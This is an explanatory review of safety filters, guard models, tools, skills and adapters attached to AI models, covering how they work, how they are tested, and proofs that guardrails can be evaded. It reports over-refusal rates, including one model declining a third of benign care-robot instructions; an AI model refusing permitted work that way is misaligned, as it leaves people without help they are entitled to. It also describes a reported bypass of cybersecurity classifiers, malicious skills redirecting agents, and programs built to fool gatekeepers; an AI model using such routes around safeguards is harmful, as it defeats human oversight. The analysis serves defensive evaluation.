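# Plug-in safety and capability modules for general-purpose AI models: whether they work, how they interact, what they cost and how they can be checked

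## What plug-in modules are and where they attach

A plug-in module is a separately supplied part that changes what an AI model does without retraining the whole model. The model it attaches to, called the base model, is a general-purpose system that has learned from an enormous body of text and can be used for almost any written task. Examples include models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Few organisations that use a base model could train one themselves, and many have no access to its inner workings, but they can still add modules to it. A hospital might put a filter in front of the model to stop harmful requests, connect it to the patient database, give it a folder of written procedures, or load a small file of extra numbers meant to improve its reading of clinical notes.

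These parts act in different places. A safety filter is a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) that reads the requests going into a model, the answers coming out, or both, and blocks or flags harmful ones. Some filters are lists of rules. Others are themselves language models, which their makers call guard models.

Tools and skills act on what the model reads and what it can call. A tool is an outside function, such as a search or a database query, and many tools now reach models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to servers that offer tools. A skill is a folder with written instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. (An agent is a model running in a loop, so that it can take actions as well as answer.)

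Adapters attach to a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that turn input into output. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains for one purpose and adds to the base model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a compact correction that is added to some of them. With removable weight modules, the developer instead trains the base model so that one kind of knowledge, such as virology, gathers in a marked group of weights that can later be deleted or switched off. These modules only loosely fit the definition of a plug-in, since they come with the base model and take effect when they are deleted or switched off.

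Tools and skills are easy to confuse. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it. It defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that picks each next action, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface through which an agent calls the skill. The skill folders that people share follow a looser format. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which sets out that format, requires a name and a description but leaves the instructions free-form, so the description has to serve as C, and authors don't have to include a stopping condition.

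Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, counts six senses of "skill" in current papers, including adapters. From here on, "skill" on its own means the folder, which is the sense that matters for marketplaces.

### One request through a full system

Suppose a hospital has installed a module of nearly every kind, and a pharmacist there consults an AI agent about a 78-year-old woman with failing kidneys who takes morphine by mouth. Her doctor wants to switch her to oxycodone. The pharmacist asks what starting dose is safe and whether oxycodone interacts with anything else on her chart.

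The pharmacist's question first goes to the input filter, which receives the text and perhaps the conversation before it. The filter can't check the chart or the answer because the chart hasn't been fetched and the answer hasn't been written. It can pass the text, block it or rewrite it. *Guardrails Process*, part of the manual for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software, gives the masking of sensitive data as an example of rewriting, so the patient's name might be removed before the text reaches the model. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, the input check by default starts at the same time as the model, so the model may be partway through its work when the check finishes.

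Whether this question should get through is a matter of policy. *Aletheia* (2026) describes an offline decision-support system for poorly equipped clinics whose filter would refuse it, as the designers intended. They don't want the model to give drug doses, so a screening program rejects five classes of request, including general drug dosing, before the software builds a prompt. The program looks for a sign of a request together with a sign of a hazard, because screening for hazards alone would reject an ordinary case note recording that a patient had 500 mg of an antibiotic that morning. It made no mistakes on 21 held-out test questions, which is encouraging, but the test was very small. A hospital that wants its pharmacists to get help with doses would need a different rule for the same question.

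After the filter, the question reaches the harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, files and skills and runs its actions. At startup, the harness has already put the name and description of every installed skill into the model's context, the text that the model reads. Agent Skills puts this at about 100 tokens per skill, where a token is a word or part of one. A description might say that the skill converts between opioid doses and applies when a patient changes drug. If the question matches that description, the model reads all of the skill's main file, SKILL.md, for which the format's recommended length is under 5,000 tokens. The main file may point to others, such as a table for patients with kidney disease, which the model opens only if the case requires them.

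Scripts are a special case because the model can run them without reading them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a model running a script to extract the fields from a PDF form without loading the script or the PDF into its context.

With staged loading, fifty installed skills take up about 5,000 tokens at the start, whereas fifty full sets of instructions at the recommended maximum length would take up 250,000. But whether the model opens a skill's folder depends heavily on one short description. If that description is vague, the model may never read the instructions inside, even if they are good.

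A skill is text and receives no input. It acts through what the model does after reading it and through any scripts the harness runs. It is hard to say in advance what a skill can affect, because its instructions can redirect any later step that the agent's permissions allow, and a malicious author can exploit this.

In the pharmacist's case, the instructions require a recent kidney reading, so the model writes a call to the chart database. The tool receives only the inputs in that call, such as a patient number and the name of a test, and nothing about opioids. Its result is then added to the context as text. That is the only effect of a lookup, but a tool that can place orders also affects what happens on the ward.

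Developers can put filters here too. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists checks on fetched documents, on the course of the conversation and on tool calls, including their inputs and results, though input and output checks are the most common. Coverage has gaps that a buyer could easily miss. In OpenAI's toolkit, when several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent, output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer, and tool checks only on the tools the developer attached them to. If the hospital's agent hands the chart search to a second agent, neither the input filter nor the output filter checks what the two agents pass to each other.

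The adapter has no separate step and is active from the model's first token, including when the model picks the skill and writes the database call. It operates on the model's internal numbers, so it can shift anything the model writes, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading it. Li lists behavioural probing (feeding in cases and observing the outputs) as the available check for adapters, and notes that they run only on a compatible base model. People can read a skill folder line by line and move it between models.

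The output filter comes last. It receives the finished answer, usually together with the question, and can pass, edit or block it. If the pharmacist gets an empty reply with a refusal code, she can't tell from that alone whether a filter or the model itself refused. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal on 10 of 610 health conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests in a clinician's voice.

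### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Llama Guard, for example, which Meta released in December 2023, is built on the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and their responses, and the team trained the model further on three quarters of them.

Each time the guard model runs, it reads one long text with four parts. The first is an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the agent's. The second is a written policy with numbered categories, each describing in plain language what it allows and forbids. The third is the conversation, and the fourth is the required answer format. Like any language model, the guard model then generates the next word, which here must be "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it lists the categories that the judged messages violate.

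An operator can change the policy because it is part of the input. However, the guard model could ignore the policy in the input and apply the one it learned during training. Inan and colleagues tried to prevent this by deleting categories from the policy in some training examples. If they deleted every category that an example violated, they changed its label to "safe".

Older classifiers infer the line between allowed and disallowed content from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the policy, so moving the line means retraining them (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the policy and the content together as input and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. Guard models can also be small. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana,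 Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion weights that, by the paper's own figures, scores close to guard models with 7 to 27 billion.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, which checks whether a request is unsafe, from response moderation, which checks whether an answer is unsafe given the request. Neither checks whether the answer is correct. For example, a wrong oxycodone dose written in clinical language falls under none of the six categories in Llama Guard's original policy, which include regulated substances and self-harm.

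Behind the one-word verdict sits a number. The guard model assigns a probability p to "unsafe", and the operator picks a threshold t and flags everything with p ≥ t. Two measures describe the result:

- recall = harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items
- false-positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

Lowering a filter's flagging threshold t can raise its recall and false positive rate but never reduce them. A filter with 99% recall may therefore be very good or may flag nearly everything, and a buyer cannot tell which from the recall alone.

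When harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can stop more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose the hospital's agent receives 10,000 questions, 50 of them harmful, and its filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 45 harmful questions and stops about 100 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its stops are mistakes. This problem tends not to show up in test sets, because they contain a far larger share of harmful prompts than a hospital would receive. For example, nearly half the prompts in the Llama Guard data were unsafe.

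Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. The term is wider than "false positive", since a filter's false positives are one cause but a base model with no filter can also over-refuse. Measuring it requires harmless test items that closely resemble harmful ones. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and used them to produce both harmful prompts and harmless ones on sensitive subjects. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) paired harmful instructions to a care robot with benign ones and found that 72 models refused 11.9% of the benign instructions on average. Most of the models refused less than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

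### A short history, and the size of the market

Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published LoRA in 2021. OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside services through plugins in March 2023, and Llama Guard came out that December. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and Agent Skills on October 16, 2025. It made the Agent Skills format an open standard two months later, and other companies adopted it quickly. On December 19, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) found Cursor, GitHub and VS Code listed as adopters on the standard's homepage, and he added OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a day later.

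The number of skills on offer has since grown rapidly, although nobody has a reliable count. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,014,000 in spring 2026, against 37,000 in a January snapshot. About 1.77 million came from marketplaces and 235,000 directly from GitHub and similar sources. Duplicates were removed only within each source, so a skill on both GitHub and a marketplace counts twice, and some of the growth may come from a wider search. Only 767,430 of the folders could be downloaded. A typical skill is small, with main instructions of about 1,200 tokens. Even allowing for many duplicates and dead links, there are far more skills than any buyer could read.

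### What "does it work?" can mean

A maker who says that a module works has usually measured one thing. The pharmacist's hospital needs answers to five questions.

1. Does the module do its job on new cases? The clearest evidence comes from a paired test, which runs the same task with and without the module and holds everything else fixed. Li and colleagues test skills this way. The cases also have to differ from those that the maker used to build the module.
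2. Does it leave the rest alone? An adapter for clinical notes might make the model worse at arithmetic, or more willing to answer requests that it used to decline.
3. Does it combine? The hospital runs one particular combination of model, harness and modules, a configuration, and its supplier may have tested each part in a different one.
4. What does it cost? Filters and skills take computing time and add delay, and a wrongly refused pharmacist has to find her answer somewhere else.
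5. Can anyone check it before use? A buyer can read a skill folder, given the time. With an adapter the buyer can only try cases, and the case that matters may not be among them.

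## The case for adding behaviour as separate modules

Programmers half a century ago already knew most of the reasons developers give for building modules. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, listed three expected benefits of splitting a program into parts. Separate groups could write the parts with little communication, a programmer could drastically change one part without changing the rest, and a reader could study the system one part at a time. He also noted that the systems most often cited as problem cases were already highly modular. Splitting a program up was evidently not enough, so he asked how to choose the parts.

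Parnas's example was a small indexing program. It reads lines of text, makes every version of each line that you get by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. One design divides the program by step, with separate parts to read the lines into memory, make the shifted versions, sort them and print them. These parts all work directly on the stored text, so if someone changes how the computer packs characters into memory, every part has to change. In the design he preferred, a single part stores the lines, and the others use it to look up, say, the third character of the second word in line 5. A change in the packing then affects only the storage part.

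Parnas called this information hiding. Each part hides one design decision from the other parts, which can use only its interface, here a short list of permitted requests and the form of the replies. He wanted interfaces to reveal as little as possible, and he criticised one of his own for revealing too much. It fixed the order of the shifted lines, which the other parts did not need, and so unnecessarily ruled out some later designs.

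If the rest of a system depends on a part only through a specification, any other part that meets the specification can replace the original. Makers of AI modules rely on something like this rule whenever they say that a customer can update or swap a module, though they rarely state it.

### Changing a module after release

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, runs with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. By June 12, Amazon researchers had found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, the US government had put export controls on the model, and Anthropic had suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.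 Anthropic restored access on July 1, nineteen days after the suspension. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one.

By contrast, Anthropic made the biology classifier less restrictive. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution (the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content), making new training data from it and retraining the classifier. In the company's own tests, the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

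Both accounts describe changes to classifiers and none to Fable 5 itself. The fallback model also changed, from Claude Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 by August. This is close to what Parnas had in mind, and it lets a developer release a model early behind a crude filter and improve the filter later, although biology users had questions blocked for two months as a result. Anthropic has argued for this flexibility since its first classifiers of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) lists the ability to update safeguards against new threats as an advantage of starting from a written constitution.

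Still, these updates took weeks. A faster update needs a module that nobody has to retrain.

### A rule changed without retraining

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is such a module, because it takes its policy as input with every item it classifies. Suppose the hospital's policy at first treats any question about a drug dose as a violation. The model should then flag the pharmacist's question about oxycodone. If the hospital adds a sentence allowing dose questions about switching a patient from one prescribed drug to another, the model should let the same question through, with no change to its weights. With an older classifier, the hospital would have to relabel the affected questions and train the model again.

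OpenAI recommends the design where a harm is new or changing, where the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or where a developer has too few examples to train on. It also suits deployers with their own rules. A video game forum may want to find posts about cheating, and a product review site may want to find fake reviews. A general safety filter is unlikely to have been trained for either task.

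The open model is based on OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding it when its judgements under a policy matched those of human experts. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies in this tool and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks in actual use. The company says this is faster than retraining a classifier.

A developer can also read the reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard writes before its verdict, which should help in finding a badly worded rule. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. A plausible explanation therefore doesn't prove that the hospital's new sentence produced the verdict.

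*AdaGuard* (2026) lists DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard alongside OpenAI's model as filters that accept free-form policies at run time. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) argue that filters now need this ability because users, organisations and regulators increasingly set the rules for systems that are already running.

Even so, *SingGuard* (2026) cautions that changing the policy in the prompt may not change the model's judgement, because the model may have memorised the names of the usual categories. Its makers trained their filter on the same content under different policies and relabelled the content for each one. This goes further than the approach of Llama Guard's makers, who deleted categories from the policy.

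The same method would be a good test for a buyer, who could write two policies that disagree about one message and see whether the verdict changes. OpenAI's internal test instead supplies several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference labels under all of them. That is demanding, but a model could still get some answers right from memory if the policies resemble those in its training. *DynaGuard* (2025) addresses this problem more directly by testing on rules that the filter has not seen.

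### Adding modules to someone else's model

A hospital that rents access to a closed model can still put a filter around it, because an ordinary filter needs only the model's input and output text. Anyone may download and modify gpt-oss-safeguard, so the hospital could run it as a filter on its own machines in front of another company's model.

Skills are easier to add than adapters, which need either access to the model's weights or a provider that will load them. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) reports that product managers and analysts write skills, and that newcomers can make and test their first in under 30 minutes with a guided tool. Skills are folders of ordinary files, so a team can track changes to them in the same system it uses for its software.

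Makers also value being able to test a module by itself. Parnas quotes a 1970 textbook that lists this as a merit of modular programs, along with being able to trace a fault to one part. Filters are well suited to separate testing. OpenAI scored gpt-oss-safeguard on collections of labelled messages with no chatbot attached, and the maker of a rival filter can run it on the public collections to compare results.

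The argument is weaker for skills. Jiang and colleagues compare a skill verified in several contexts to a tested library function, which is more reliable than code written on the spot. But a library function should return the same result whichever program calls it, while a skill does nothing until a model reads it, so any test of the skill also tests that model.

### One base model for many users

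The same knowledge can help one person make a vaccine and another make a weapon, so a developer may want to give different users different abilities. Modules are a cheap way to do this. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, it also released Mythos 5 to a small group of people who defend computer systems. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that lifts the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic (2026) calls the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, "two configurations" of one model.

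In these products, the restricted ability stays in the model, and the safeguards have to catch each attempt to use it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) want to remove the ability itself for users who don't need it. Their ideal is a separate model for each group of users, trained without the material that the group shouldn't have. This is expensive. With four restricted subjects, a developer who wanted one model with none of them and one model for each would have to pay for five training runs.

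Roland and colleagues instead train a single model with a removable module for each subject. The training cost doesn't depend on how many versions the developer offers, so in this example it is a fifth of the cost of training separate models. If the modules work in any combination, keeping or removing each of the four gives 2⁴ = 16 versions. A developer who publishes a model's weights could delete the dangerous modules first. Roland and colleagues have tried the method only on models with up to 5 billion weights, and they don't know whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would make the modules less separate.

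Other modules also spread costs across several uses. An operator can keep one copy of a base model running and attach a small adapter for each use. Much of the saving from skills is in engineering time. Anthropic presents them as an alternative to building a custom agent for every job.

### What has to hold for the software argument to carry over

Parnas's rule gives these benefits only if someone has specified the module's interface and the module's effect stays inside it. AI modules vary widely in how well they meet these two conditions.

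A filter that reads text and returns a verdict comes close to meeting the first condition. When it passes a request unchanged, the base model receives exactly what it would have received without the filter, so the filter can't have made that answer worse. The second condition is harder to meet because the specification is a policy written in ordinary language. Two guard models may accept the same policy in the same format but apply it differently. If a hospital swaps one for the other, the programming interface stays the same, but its pharmacists may find different questions blocked.

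Some makers have also found reasons to break the separation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company's earlier filters judged requests and answers separately and missed harm that showed only when the two were read together. The replacement judges them together, and its first stage reads the base model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Anthropic says this method takes little compute and is harder to fool. In Parnas's terms, however, reading activations resembles reading the lines straight out of memory. Anthropic presumably has to refit that stage whenever it changes the base model, and a customer without access to the activations could not build one.

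Tools have the best-specified interfaces, at least for the format of inputs and outputs. Anthropic argues, much as Parnas did, that separating skills from the other layers of an agent makes the system comprehensible and "allows each piece to evolve independently". But a skill folder's interface only has to include a name and a description. The interface that Jiang and colleagues define also lists the skill's inputs and outputs, and it includes a stopping condition because without one the caller can't tell when to resume. Even a folder with all of this would not settle whether the first condition is met, since a skill can redirect any later step.

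Weight modules are simple to switch on and off, but training has to separate the abilities in the module from those in the rest of the model. Roland and colleagues name overlapping abilities as a limit on every method of this kind. If making vaccines and making weapons draw on much of the same knowledge, there may be no clean way to separate them, and removing one ability will damage the other.

### Which claims a test could settle

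Some of these claims can be checked without an experiment. A buyer can see that a filter runs in front of a closed model, and a developer can count training runs. The claims about behaviour need experiments, with a different test for each.

If a module can change without disturbing the rest of the system, replacing it should not affect results on unrelated tasks. Testers can check this by running the whole system on the same tasks before and after the swap, including unrelated ones. To see whether testing a filter alone is enough, they could rank several filters by their scores in isolation, then by their performance inside a working system. If the two rankings differ much, the isolated scores are a poor guide for buyers.

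To test whether a removed ability is gone or only hidden, Roland and colleagues briefly retrain each model on about half a million tokens from the restricted subject and measure how much of the ability returns. This amount of retraining represents what an adversary with limited means could do. They expect that an adversary with far more data or computing power could partly recover the ability, even in a model that never saw the subject during its original training.

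## The case that added modules cannot be relied on

Sceptics argue that some failures would remain however carefully a developer built and tested a module. Two of their arguments concern filters. One borrows from mathematical logic and holds that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. The other is that a small filter can't reliably judge text that a larger model can interpret better. A third argument concerns adapters and other modules that change a model's weights. All of a model's behaviours share those weights, so a change meant for one behaviour may alter others.

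### No finite set of rules is enough

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US government's standards institute, says his proof shows that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts", meaning prompts written to make a system break its own policy. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June. The preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) had already set out the steps.

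The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which is based on the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the shortest program that prints a string with no pattern is about as long as the string itself.

Vassilev assumes at first that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. He treats every guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. Let Γ be the set of prompts that the policy blocks. The argument has five steps.

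1. Γ is infinite, because anyone can add harmless words to a blocked prompt and get a longer blocked prompt.
2. Pick a number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many prompts x in Γ, the statement T, "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", is therefore true.
3. Now write a program that searches through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
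4. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else. For large n, it is much shorter than n bits.
5. If the checker ever accepted a proof of T, this short program would output x, and T would be false. So the checker never accepts T for any x, although T is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that prints it.

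A system that refuses everything has a Γ that contains every possible prompt. All five steps still hold for this system, yet no prompt gets past it. Vassilev sets no condition that would exclude it, such as a minimum share of harmless requests that a system must answer.

The definition of Γ causes a further problem. If Γ contains the prompts that the system actually blocks, by definition none of them gets through. If it contains the prompts that the policy forbids, whether or not the system catches them, the search in step 3 needs a routine that picks out exactly those prompts. That routine would be a perfect filter, which the proof is supposed to rule out. A second theorem covers real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length, but it uses the same method and has the same gap.

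The proof also gives no estimate of how much work it would take to find a prompt that gets through. Vassilev acknowledges that it gives attackers no method for finding one, which he sees as an opportunity for defenders.

Other papers have firmer results, but these concern programs that an agent asks a computer to run, rather than prompts. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no guardrail can block every dangerous program while allowing every safe one, if "dangerous" describes what a program does rather than how its code reads. A guardrail that refuses everything blocks the safe programs too. A list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if one of the tools can run any code it receives. When programs have fixed limits on time and memory, it is possible in principle to determine which are dangerous, but doing so is impractical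 in general.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians don't know. A gatekeeper that never admits an unsafe program must therefore reject some safe ones. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) uses the same measure of program length as Vassilev and similarly concludes that a fixed verifier that never wrongly approves anything can't certify every case that complies with the policy. In both papers, a strict gatekeeper's mistakes are over-refusals, which let nothing harmful through.

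These theorems all concern the worst case, but a hospital doesn't need a gatekeeper that is right about every possible program. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each one for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones whose status he could establish. But when he wrote programs to defeat particular gatekeepers, every gatekeeper that used less than the full time allowance misjudged the program written against it. The theorems therefore matter little for programs that are unsafe by accident, but a good deal more for programs written to fool the gatekeeper.

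An operator can also block a forbidden action when a program attempts it, rather than try to predict whether it will. The hospital doesn't have to prove that a skill's script will never place a drug order if the script has no permission to place one. This works for actions that software can recognise, such as an order, but bad advice in an answer is much harder to intercept.

Vassilev told NIST that defenders should aim to make a new exploit cost more to find than attackers can afford. He recommends that organisations constantly search for weaknesses in their own systems, update the guardrails after each discovery, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. His advice partly supports using modules that a developer can update separately, like Fable 5's classifiers.

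The proof can't establish whether defenders can push the cost that high, which is an empirical question. Vassilev also warns that attackers soon reuse an exploit found in one company's system on others with the same weakness, so they may be able to spread the cost of one discovery over many targets.

### A filter weaker than the model it guards

Safety filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect. A large model may understand a rare language, a technical term or a hint that a small filter misses. The filter then passes the request and the model answers it.

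Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) formalize this worry as a theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the model. The filter's developers can query the model during training, but the filter lacks full access to the model's weights and must run much faster than the model. It must also let innocent prompts through with high probability, so it cannot refuse everything.

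Ball and colleagues prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts that defeat every such filter. These prompts make the model produce harmful output, and the filter can't tell them from the innocent ones. They also find similar barriers for filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them.

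Ball and colleagues object to making the filter as powerful as the model. They argue that its makers would then have to make the filter itself safe, and that if they could do that, they might as well use it instead of the model.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that the models people use are like it. Ball and colleagues had to construct theirs specially, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later become real ones. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had once seemed only theoretical. This history is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary filter fails.

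A more direct reply is that judging a text is often easier than producing it. Suppose the hospital wants to block every answer that states a drug dose. The filter only has to detect a quantity next to a drug's name, which takes far less knowledge than working out the dose. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

Their theorem about output filters covers cases where the harm is hard to judge, and in these cases a filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model. They give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. The hospital would have a similar difficulty if it wanted to block only the wrong doses, because the filter would need to know the right ones.

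Some requests are hard for a filter of any size to judge because the text doesn't show what the user intends. Vassilev gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a question about history or academic cryptography, or a request for help with an attack. The operator has to find out more about the user or decide on a rule for ambiguous requests.

A filter can also use the activations that the large model computes while reading a request, which may reflect a meaning that a small filter would miss in the text. Ball and colleagues' conclusion does not rule this out, because it applies only to filters outside the model's internals. The first stage of Anthropic's newer classifiers already works this way. With a closed model, though, the hospital would have to trust the developer's filter or use one that reads only text.

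### Behaviours that share weights

Because a model's behaviours share weights, an adapter that the hospital trains on clinical notes can also change which requests the model refuses. Some researchers have hoped to avoid this by finding the part of the weights that holds the model's safety training and protecting it from later changes.

The part of a model responsible for safety could be a set of directions rather than a particular group of weights. Any change to a model's weights has a direction, just as a step on a map goes some distance east and some distance north, except that a model has billions of axes. A set of directions defines a subspace. If safety had its own subspace, a developer could remove the part of any later change that fell inside it and keep the rest.

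Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five open Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. They compared each model before and after alignment training, the stage that teaches a raw model to give helpful answers and refuse harmful requests, and extracted the strongest directions of the change. They then trained the aligned model further, once on 20,000 maths problems and once on 4,000 harmful questions and answers. For each kind of training, they measured how much of the change in weights fell within the alignment directions:

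share = ‖PΔ‖² ÷ ‖Δ‖²

Here Δ is the change in the weights, P keeps only the part of that change in the chosen directions, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The share of the change in these directions followed the same pattern for harmful training as for maths training. If the directions were specific to safety, the share should have been larger for harmful training.

Keeping only the part of the maths training that lay in these directions, however, improved the model's maths more than keeping an equally large part in random directions. Likewise, keeping the part of the harmful training that lay in them made the model more harmful than keeping a random part of the same size. Any training seems to have a strong effect in these directions.

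A more practical experiment trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, to test whether filtering the resulting change to the model could remove the harm and keep the maths improvement. Without filtering, training raised the maths accuracy of the Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 61% to 73%, and its harm score, on a scale of 1 to 5, from 1.47 to 1.99. One filtered version scored 68% and 1.76, keeping a little over half of both the maths improvement and the added harm. Ponkshe and colleagues found no filter of this kind that removed harm selectively.

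The team also compared the main directions of the changes from each kind of training. Alignment training and harmful training push a model's safety in opposite ways, so if there were a safety subspace, their directions should overlap heavily. Instead, the largest overlap was between the maths training and the harmful training. The team ran both itself from the same starting model, which could explain that overlap. But a shared starting point doesn't explain why, in versions that the team had also trained for safety itself, the safety training overlapped most with the maths training.

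In a final experiment, harmful and harmless prompts also produced activations with overlapping main directions. This doesn't rule out filters that read activations. A simple classifier can separate two groups of prompts whose activations spread out along the same directions, as long as the groups lie on opposite sides of a line.

The study tested small models and used maths as its only measure of usefulness. It also looked only for linear subspaces, so safety could still be separate in some more complicated way. More importantly, nobody had trained these models to keep safety apart from their other abilities. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for storing them separately, so it isn't surprising that researchers can't separate them afterwards.

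Separation may have to be part of the training from the start, as in Roland and colleagues' removable modules. But each of those modules covers a single subject, whereas a tendency to refuse harmful requests applies across all subjects and may be harder to confine to one place. Training for separation also has to happen before the customer gets the model, so a hospital that buys an adapter for an existing model should test what the model refuses, as well as how it reads clinical notes, once the adapter is in place.

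## The view that only the complete system can be tested

Some researchers think a module has no fixed quality that its maker could measure once, because its effect may change from one configuration to the next. They would therefore test every kind of module in the complete system. Li and colleagues, who built SkillsBench, call the benefit of skills "an empirical property of a specific agent stack", meaning a particular model in a particular harness. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came to the same conclusion in *SWE-Skills-Bench* after testing 98 public programming skills.

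One of those skills covers testing code with a program called Vitest, which wasn't installed in the project the agents worked on. OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini, installed what it needed on only four of ten tasks without the skill but on all ten with it, and its average score rose by 41 points. The other three configurations installed the software on nine or ten tasks without the skill, so it brought them no consistent benefit. Han and colleagues therefore describe a skill's usefulness as the difference between what an agent does with it and what the agent would have done without it.

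The agent also has to be able to follow the instructions. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam-scheduling task whose skills favour integer programming, a demanding mathematical method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in Codex, solved the task in all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5, also running in Codex, solved it every time with the same skills. In one attempt its solver process was cut off too, but it switched to a simpler method that the task allowed.

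Safety engineers have long judged systems as a whole. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that they assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2024 essay for AI Snake Oil, *AI safety is not a model property*, compares building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Modules may likewise have some properties of their own and others that depend on where they run.

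### The paired test

If what matters is a module's effect, a score with the module installed isn't enough. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks with a skill might have completed 80% without it. The paired test therefore measures a difference:

effect = score with the module − score without it

Both scores come from the same tasks, so a difficult task lowers both and doesn't distort the difference. The model version, tools and time limits also have to match. Memory is easy to overlook. Some harnesses keep notes between sessions, so a later run could benefit from an earlier run's notes. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a test design with no results yet, bases its main comparison on runs that each start in a new workspace with no shared history.

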